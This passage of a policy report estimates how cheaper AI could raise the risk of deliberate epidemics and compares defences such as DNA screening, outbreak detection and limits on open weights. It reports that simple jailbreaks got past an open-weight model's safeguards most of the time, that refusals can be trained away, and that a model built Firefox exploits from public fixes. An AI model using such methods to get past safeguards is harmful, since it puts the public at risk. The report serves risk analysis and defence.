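| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,000–305,000) |

The brackets give the range that Righetti thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

To get these results, he changes the STEM graduates' laboratory success rate, doubles the PhDs' to 40%, and raises everyone else's to 1%. He leaves the operational rates alone because he thinks AI's help with planning would roughly cancel out the newcomers' lower ability. He also doubles the attempt rates of the two less expert groups, because people might be more willing to try something that is likely to work.

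Making the changes one at a time, with the central values from the first table, shows how much each contributes.

| Change, added to those above it | Capable people | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 97,500 | 0.15% | 1 |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 617,500 | 0.47% | 3.0 times |
| PhDs' rises from 20% to 40% | 637,000 | 0.58% | 3.8 times |
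| Everyone else's rises from 0.05% to 1% | 1,131,000 | 0.68% | 4.4 times |
| Attempt rates double for STEM graduates and everyone else | 1,131,000 | 1.13% | 7.4 times |

If attempt rates had stayed the same, the risk would have risen by a factor of 4.4 rather than about seven. Nearly half of the added risk comes from the doubled attempt rates, which don't reflect any increase in capability. A laboratory trial could confirm the first change but couldn't directly measure the last.

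The table also shows that risk depends on which people become capable, not just how many. Doubling the PhDs' success adds 19,500 people and 0.12 percentage points of risk. The next change adds 494,000 people from the least expert group but slightly less risk, because Righetti thinks each of them is a thirtieth as likely to try as a PhD. If AI helped only the PhDs, the number of capable people would grow by 20% and the risk by 76%. If Righetti is right about who is likely to attack, this supports the specialists who worry more about experts than about novices.

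In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

Nobody has shown that AI meets the laboratory condition. Mid-2025 models gave novices no significant advantage in the main laboratory trial. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed forecasters afterwards, and their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 2030 figure is only about four percentage points above the success rate without AI in the original trial. Righetti's scenario requires a gain of ten points, although his test involves a different task and people with degrees. But the institute notes that AI has recently improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

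### What the reviewers changed

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) to review the model and enter their own numbers. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% (0.01–1%) before the AI scenario and 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) with it. This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning, which probably moved their answers closer to his.

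The reviewers disagreed with Righetti more about the number of capable people. The median expert thought this number would grow from 75,000 to 350,000 and the risk would triple from 0.2% to 0.6%. That proportional increase in capable people is less than half of Righetti's. One reviewer expected the cost of DNA, chemicals and equipment to limit how many people AI could help. At least three chose not to raise the attempt rates, and one of them called doing so "too speculative". Reviewers were also divided over whether people with technical degrees are more or less likely than others to become violent extremists, which affects how much risk newly capable people would add.

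In several cases, two reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same input that didn't overlap, so at least one must have been overconfident. The uncertainty also grew at each stage of the calculation. The reviewers' ranges typically spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

Righetti's ranges with and without AI overlap too. His upper figure without AI, 1.4%, is higher than his central figure with it. The same unknowns affect both figures, so the overlap doesn't mean that AI may make no difference. If a released virus had a 10% chance of causing an epidemic instead of 20%, both risks would halve and the sevenfold increase would remain. The increase depends far more on how the groups compare with one another. If only PhDs tried, the risk would double. If all three groups were equally likely to try, and AI didn't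 change that, the risk would rise almost twelvefold, in line with the number of capable people.

The central figures also understate the risk because the ranges are wide. They are medians, so the true rate is as likely to be above them as below, but the possible values extend much further above. When the true rate is unknown, the best estimate of the chance for the coming year is the average of all the possibilities, which is higher than the median. If the ranges follow a lognormal curve, a lopsided shape that Righetti uses for several inputs, the averages are about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it.

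### The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked a larger group of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for forecasts without first showing them a model. Righetti also used the survey to help set the inputs to his own model, so the two sources overlap. He says he didn't know the survey's median risk when he made his own estimate.

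The definitions differ enough that the percentages can't be compared directly.

| | Righetti's model | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the epidemic | One to five people acting alone | Anyone |
| Intention | Deliberate attacks only | Attacks and accidents |
| Deaths | More than 10,000 | More than 100,000 |
| Period | A year under given conditions | 2028 |
| Chance without the AI condition | 0.15% | 0.3% |
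| Chance with the AI condition | 1.05% | 1.5% |

The survey's higher death threshold should make its figures lower than Righetti's, but its inclusion of accidents, larger groups and states should make them higher. These differences might cancel out, so the similar results are only weak evidence that either is right. Accidents also make the increase harder to interpret. If they made up 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% and AI didn't affect them, a fivefold rise in the total, to 1.5%, would require the chance of a deliberate epidemic to rise sevenfold, from 0.2% to 1.4%.

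The participants considered 13 possible AI capabilities. The median expert's 1.5% forecast was conditional on one of them, which was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. But when the researchers ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025.

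In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey of 77 forecasters, conducted after o3 had passed the test, the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, so it would be a mistake to treat 1.5% as the current risk. The later survey's question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. The first group may have assumed that a model good enough to pass the test would also be a great help in the laboratory. If so, they were forecasting the risk from a more dangerous kind of AI than the one that passed.

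Another condition, closer to Righetti's, was that AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, but at 0.4% if strong safeguards were also in place. The safeguards described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* included measures to stop users from getting round a model's refusals, a legal duty for companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders, and a requirement that frontier models have closed weights.

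The experts therefore thought that safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Their 0.4% estimate assumes that DNA screening is in place and that the most capable models never reach private computers. The argument about falling costs assumes that these models do reach private computers, so the estimate shouldn't reassure anyone who expects control of the models to fail.

The later survey also measured how forecasts change with the level of laboratory success. The next table compares its results with those of Righetti and his expert reviewers.

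| Source | Assumed increase in capability | Increase in forecast risk |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 11 times as many capable people | 7 times |
| Righetti's six expert reviewers | 4.7 times as many capable people | 3 times |
| Later survey, 25% of novices succeed instead of 5% | 5 times the success | 2.3 times |
| Later survey, 50% succeed instead of 5% | 10 times the success | 4.3 times |

Novices' success in a trial is not the same as the number of capable people, but every median forecast in the table has risk rising less than proportionally with capability. Individual forecasts varied widely. In the later survey, a quarter of forecasters put the initial risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Forecasts moved closer together after participants saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, though this agreement doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts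 are accurate.

### Where falling costs would enter

These estimates compare two fixed situations, one with a certain AI capability and one without. They don't cover yearly changes in the price of AI or how long it would take to get from the first situation to the second.

In Righetti's model, the price of AI might not matter for much longer. He excludes people who can't spend at least $10,000 on a laboratory, which is several times what a hundred hours with a leading open-weight model cost in late 2026. Once AI costs so much less than the equipment, further price drops add few people who could afford an attack. Falling costs would matter mainly by letting somebody train and publish a good enough AI model sooner. After that, the number of capable people would depend more on the price of equipment and on how quickly people learned to use the AI model.

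Even a low yearly risk adds up over several years. One person quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) accepts that there are many barriers to making a biological weapon, but asks how likely it is that nobody will succeed in the next five years, given how many people now work in the field. As a rough illustration using Righetti's figures, the 892,000 additional people in his AI scenario add 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk, or about 0.1 points for every 100,000 people. This corresponds to 0.05 attempts per million newcomers each year, each with a 20% chance of causing an epidemic.

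The table shows the chance of at least one epidemic in ten years, starting from 100,000 capable people and a yearly risk of 0.15%. The growth rates are invented. The middle column uses the attempt rate implied by Righetti's results, and the columns on either side use a tenth and ten times that rate.

| Capable population | 0.005 attempts per million newcomers | 0.05 per million | 0.5 per million |
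|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Grows by 25% a year, to about 750,000 | 1.7% | 3.8% | 22% |
| Doubles every two years, to 2.3 million | 2.1% | 7.7% | 48% |
| Jumps to 1 million in the first year and stays there | 2.4% | 10% | 60% |

A comparison of two fixed situations, like Righetti's, corresponds to the first and last rows. Gradual growth gives a lower ten-year total than the sudden jump, even when it ends with more capable people, because most of them become capable late in the period. But under gradual growth, the yearly risk is still rising when the ten years end. With the middle attempt rate, a population that doubles every two years has a yearly risk of 2.3% by year ten, more than twice the 1.05% that follows the jump.

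The newcomers' attempt rate matters more in this table than the speed of growth. Because the model multiplies its inputs, the least certain input affects the estimate most. Righetti's range for the attempt rate among STEM graduates is 0.003 to 0.3 per million, a factor of 100. His ranges span a factor of about 24 for the number of capable people in the AI scenario and a factor of four for the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.

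He chose the central attempt rate, 0.03 per million, by comparing such attacks with other rare crimes. Past plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons suggested about 0.01, and assassination attempts on American presidents about 0.1. Some survey respondents gave answers as high as 100 per million, but he thought they might have misunderstood the question. He suggests that governments could estimate the rate more accurately with information they keep private.

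Raising ability and willingness together also increases expected deaths by more than the sum of their separate effects. When Righetti raised only the STEM graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their attempt rate, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000 a year. When he raised both, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

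In some older forecasts that follow risk over time, the risk rises and then falls. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates the yearly chance, implied by forecasts, that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of the world's population. Among 14 specialists, the chance rose from 0.18% a year before 2030 to 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, then fell to 0.05%. The chance implied by superforecasters' answers changed much less, from 0.04% to 0.06% and then 0.05%.

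The specialists' first figure is slightly higher than Righetti's 0.15%, though it is for an event thousands of times deadlier than his minimum. Their figure covers engineered pathogens from any source, but the mismatch is still a reason not to trust any one panel's numbers. The later fall is also surprising, because the risk should rise as more people become capable. Either the specialists expected defences to catch up after 2050, or they hadn't worked out the annual risk their long-range answers implied.

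## Can defences improve before dangerous capabilities spread?

A dangerous capability usually appears first in the models of a few rich companies, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. This adaptation window runs from when people first know about the capability to when it becomes widely available. In hacking, the clearest case so far, it lasted less than five months. Defenders repaired a lot of software in that time, but a model that anyone could download could still break into a major web browser afterwards. Most biological defences take longer to build than software takes to repair, but many would keep working however cheap AI became.

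### How much time is there?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". Frontier models show what cheap models will soon be able to do, so governments and companies can start building defences before most attackers have the capability.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen this period. Developers can slow the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping their newest models closed. Researchers can also forecast it earlier, for instance by running trials of how much AI helps people in the laboratory. The window therefore has two parts:

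adaptation window = warning before the capability appears + time until it is widely available

If forecasters gave six months' warning before the first closed model gained a dangerous capability, and open-weight models caught up eight months after it did, defenders would have 14 months to prepare. An extra month of warning would give them as much additional time as delaying open-weight models by a month, without restricting anyone.

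Toner thought the window for known pathogens had already opened, because OpenAI had reported in early 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making them. The main laboratory trial later found no significant benefit from models of that period, so the warning may have been premature. If the warning was right, nearly two years of the window have passed.

Many defences take longer than a few months. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, far faster than any earlier vaccine. Billions of people waited longer for a dose. Nobody can start on a vaccine for a new virus until the virus is known, so the adaptation window is useful mainly for preparing factories, trials and general methods. Governments can also take a long time to introduce rules, and their successors can soon revoke them. President Biden's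 October 2023 executive order on AI included rules on screening DNA orders, and President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible defences by where they act in a chain of events. A company develops a capability, users get access to it, somebody uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Controls on AI models act on the first two steps, and the paper calls everything that acts later "adaptation". Some adaptations make dangerous use harder or riskier, which lowers the number of capable people (N) or the share who try (m). Others make an attempt less likely to work or limit the damage once it has begun, which lowers the share of attempts that cause mass casualties (s).

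They compare this with climate policy, in which countries cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They warn that knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee a response. Society took decades to act against smoking after its effects became common knowledge.

### What happened with hacking

An exploit is a program or technique that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner doesn't allow. An attack on a power grid or a hospital could kill people, although exploits are not themselves mass-casualty weapons. They are relevant here because the ability to create them is a dangerous AI skill that has already spread from one closed model to models that can be downloaded for free, and several organisations measured how quickly it spread.

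In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website.

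In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

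The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI cautioned that these results did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos's large jump.

The next test seemed to suggest that defences would not improve in time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how Moonshot's model did in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and in a test of building exploits for known flaws.

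| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the attack | None reported | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Known flaws, out of 41, for which the model built the most serious kind of exploit | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was further behind than the step counts suggest, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out. The simulation was also easier than most real attacks because it had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

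Within weeks the gap had narrowed sharply. On 14 August Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company let selected security partners use the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

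Z.ai then published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Barry's broader measure of hacking ability for Epoch AI shows a larger gap, with GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Both results fit AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, although Kimi K3's results had seemed to point to a longer one.

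### What did defenders repair in time?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos. The company fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Project Glasswing's total of more than 10,000 counts vulnerabilities that defenders found, whether or not they repaired them.

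*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack let a web page read files on a visitor's computer, cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours. The model exploited flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its public code but not yet in the version users had. Some of those public fixes helped the model develop its attacks.

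The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research in total, including early tests and building a realistic environment. A first attacker might face a similar bill, but anyone who obtained the finished set-up would pay only the $1,000.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after the researchers had spent about another $100,000, though they warn that a better model or better instructions might succeed. They also reported a previously unknown Firefox flaw that the recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Both browsers now get weekly updates, and the researchers recommend updating them even more often.

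More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, considers this a reason to doubt the case for banning them. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that access to a capability doesn't immediately lead to disaster, even in a field with many financially motivated criminals. But a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which tools an attacker used.

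### Why biology may be harder to defend

A software company can write one repair and send it to hundreds of millions of computers within days. A vaccine has to go through safety trials, and then factories have to produce it and health workers have to inject it into one person at a time. Some people will refuse it, and some will respond poorly.

Software defenders can attack their own programs and fix whatever fails, but public health agencies can't release a virus to find out how well a city would cope. Even laboratory work on dangerous pathogens can lead to accidents, or produce knowledge that helps attackers more than it helps anyone else. An AI model that finds a flaw in a program can also often suggest the repair, whereas knowing how to make a virus is much less useful for working out how to stop it.

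Some people hope that the newest AI models can always defend against attacks planned with older ones, for example by designing vaccines. Toner thinks this could sometimes work but treats it as only one part of preparing. Better design would shorten the first stage of making a vaccine, but trials, manufacturing and distribution would still take time.

A person making a virus would need weeks or months, a workspace and physical supplies, whereas GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took only 12 hours. These requirements give defenders more time after a model becomes public, and give suppliers, colleagues and police more chances to notice. This advantage shrinks if better AI advice or automated laboratories make the work faster.

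Companies also survive thousands of break-ins a year and learn from many of them, whereas the first successful attack with a contagious weapon might be catastrophic.

### Defences that don't depend on controlling models

Biological defences act on what an attacker needs or on what happens after a pathogen's release, so they work the same way whether the attacker used a closed model, a private copy of an open one or no AI at all. Defences that rely on controlling models stop working once that control is lost. The table gives a rough assessment of each defence.

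| Defence | What it mainly lowers | Does it last as AI gets cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | N, and m if people fear being reported | Yes, unless suppliers skip the checks or people can easily make DNA themselves |
| Early detection of outbreaks | s | Yes |
| Protective equipment | s | Yes, if somebody maintains the stocks |
| Vaccines and treatments | s | Yes, and AI may speed up their development |
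| Safeguards on hosted models | N, and m if people fear being reported | Mostly until an open-weight model has the same ability |
| Filtering of training data | N | Only while every capable developer does it |
| Limits on publishing weights | N | For a time, which shortens as more developers can train such models |

Checks on DNA orders and customers lower N directly by stopping some people who have the knowledge from getting the materials. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, so a voluntary system protects much less than its coverage suggests. If one country makes checks a legal duty, attackers can still turn to suppliers elsewhere. Cheaper AI doesn't remove this barrier, but it could disappear if machines for making DNA at home become cheap.

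Early detection and protective equipment work best together. Suppose each infected person infects two others until masks, cleaner air and staying at home cut that number to 0.8. New infections then decline, but the total depends heavily on when these measures start. It is about 6,000 if they start after ten rounds of infection and nearly 200,000 if they start after fifteen. Monitoring that finds the outbreak five rounds sooner therefore reduces the total more than thirtyfold, provided the equipment is already in storage and people use it.

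None of this requires knowing which virus an attacker will choose. The same is true of some medical research that Toner suggests, such as antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can quickly switch to a new product. Such measures would be useful even without an attack, because they would also save lives in natural epidemics. Toner stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these only as examples.

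However, even a permanent defence can fall behind the growth of N. If N doubled every year, a one-time improvement that halved s would offset only one year of growth, and one that cut s by nine-tenths would offset a little over three. Permanent defences are therefore much more useful if something also limits the growth of N. The need for equipment, supplies and patience may do so, and screening strengthens that limit.

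Defences can multiply one another's effects. If screening halved the number of capable people, and detection and protective equipment together halved the share of attempts that caused mass casualties, the expected number of successful attacks would fall by three-quarters. But the benefit could be smaller, because the attackers who got past screening would probably be the most skilled.

### Safeguards on hosted models

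A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and report users. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* shows that refusals vary widely. Experts wrote 398 prompts about dangerous biology that models should refuse to answer for the general public, and 144 harmless prompts that models should always answer. SecureBio then tested 52 models from ten developers on them.

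The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, and the least cautious refused fewer than a tenth. Even the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half. A model could be cautious and still useful, since almost every model answered almost every harmless question. The lowest-scoring model answered 75% of them, and most of the mistakes involved questions close to a dangerous topic.

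SecureBio concludes that strong safeguards on closed models give little practical security if equally capable open-weight models will answer the same questions. The BioTIER results probably make open models look safer than they are, because it tests them before anyone tampers with them, and anyone with a copy can train away most refusals. In hacking tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in this comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models.

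Safeguards on hosted models still have some value after an open-weight model catches up. Some would-be attackers would use whatever chatbot they already had, and the company running it might notice them. Others would have to find, set up and learn to use the open model, which stops the least capable and least determined. These effects probably matter most for the impulsive people Amodei worries about, and least for a careful scientist.

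Developers can also change the safeguards on hosted models after release. During SecureBio's three-month study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer. Safeguards can therefore weaken or improve without users hearing about it.

### Safeguards inside open-weight models

Developers can try to build protection into a model's weights by filtering its training data. They remove documents about dangerous biology before training, so the model never learns their contents. A model that has been trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge, and a little extra training can undo the refusals. With filtered data, an attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

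That makes filtering more promising than refusals for open-weight models. It would lower N by the number of people who couldn't supply the missing knowledge themselves. But a model with strong general reasoning could still work from papers its owner gave it, so filtering would do less to stop someone with good sources. It would also make the model less useful to honest virologists. Bernardi and colleagues describe the same trade-off for "unlearning", a method that removes knowledge after training. They consider it harder to undo than most other safeguards, but say it could hinder students and disease researchers.

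Filtering is also voluntary for each developer. One sufficiently capable model trained on unfiltered data would undo the benefit, and more organisations could produce one as training costs fall.

### Limits on publishing weights

Keeping a model's weights private delays growth in the number of people able to attempt an attack, because it delays access for everyone who can't train or steal an equivalent model. Falling costs shorten that delay. As a rough illustration, suppose a control makes a dangerous capability ten times as expensive to obtain. The price would return to its earlier level after about two years if the underlying cost fell threefold each year, or after one year if it fell tenfold.

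*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion. Each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of getting it, so more actors seek it as the cost falls. Eventually there may be more of them than a government can monitor. Export controls and similar measures delay this for a limited time, which a government can extend by choosing enforcement methods whose costs rise little as the number of actors grows. Sytsma recommends using the delay to guard the specific inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, because these may stay scarce after the models become widely available. For biology, that suggests screening and control of materials.

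Current American policy seems to leave a gap around open models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risks, but it doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such a framework can improve the safeguards on hosted models, but those safeguards can't be applied to open models.

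### Should governments try to stop the spread?

Supporters of state-led non-proliferation think delay isn't enough and want governments to control who can obtain the most dangerous models, much as they control nuclear material. They usually propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and requiring safeguards on the models that people can use. Some add that the United States and China should enforce these limits together, since neither wants terrorists to have mass-casualty weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now.

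The best argument for limiting how many people have dangerous capabilities concerns weapons that are much harder to defend against than to use. If a cheap virus could spread too fast for vaccines or any other protective measure to stop it, better preparation would never make the world safe while millions of people could make one, so their number would have to be limited. Supporters of limits also point out that nuclear controls did not prevent peaceful uses such as cancer treatment and power stations.

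Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Something similar happens with AI as a given capability moves from giant data centres to home computers. Bernardi and colleagues note that by 2024, four years after OpenAI released GPT-3, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 required.

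A limit on hardware that people also use for games and work would be hard to enforce. A supporter could reply that an imperfect limit still saves lives, and that the alternative may be worse. That is a serious point if millions of deaths are at stake, but it doesn't solve the enforcement problem.

Other critics fear what governments would do with such control. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that real enforcement would need licences for new models and limits on open weights. These measures, they say, would give officials continuing power over what people may build, publish and research. They ask supporters to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.

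Supporters of non-proliferation reply that states already hold nuclear weapons without letting one official use them freely. They suggest spreading authority over the strongest AI systems among many people, so that no small group could turn them against the public. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a powerful AI model, unlike a nuclear weapon, could help with everyday government tasks such as surveillance, propaganda and policing, which would give officials more opportunities to abuse it.

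Kapoor and Narayanan would prioritise resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and have been free to download, yet they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems. For biology, they recommend screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. They also warn that a policy based mainly on restricting models could fail all at once if someone found a much cheaper way to train them.

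Their software example is a poor guide to biology, where defenders don't have the same advantage. They raise a more serious objection themselves, that the American government has been slow to invest in resilience. Resilience requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies quickly. If nobody is going to build the defences, a restriction that works for a year is better than nothing.

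Writing in Interconnects, Lambert objects that a country that banned open models would probably lose its influence over the technology for good, because the best ones would come from somewhere else. He also argues that nobody should have to rely on one private company to judge the safety of essential infrastructure, and asks whether organisations could adapt strong open models to harden their own systems. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

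In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than the institutions they attack, as when a ransomware gang changes its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Lambert's point about leadership is also stronger against a ban in one country than against a rule that both the United States and China enforce. He accepts that hacking might prove too dangerous a skill to publish, and says he doesn't know how much software defenders can repair before open models catch up.

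The two sides agree more on what to do next than on the long-term goal. Toner favours keeping frontier models closed at first, Kapoor and Narayanan think early government testing could give defenders useful time, and Lambert calls the delay before open models catch up a blessing. They disagree mainly with people who want to stop dangerous capabilities from ever spreading. For biological weapons, a short delay seems worth having if governments use it to build screening, monitoring and stocks of equipment, but otherwise it only postpones the danger.
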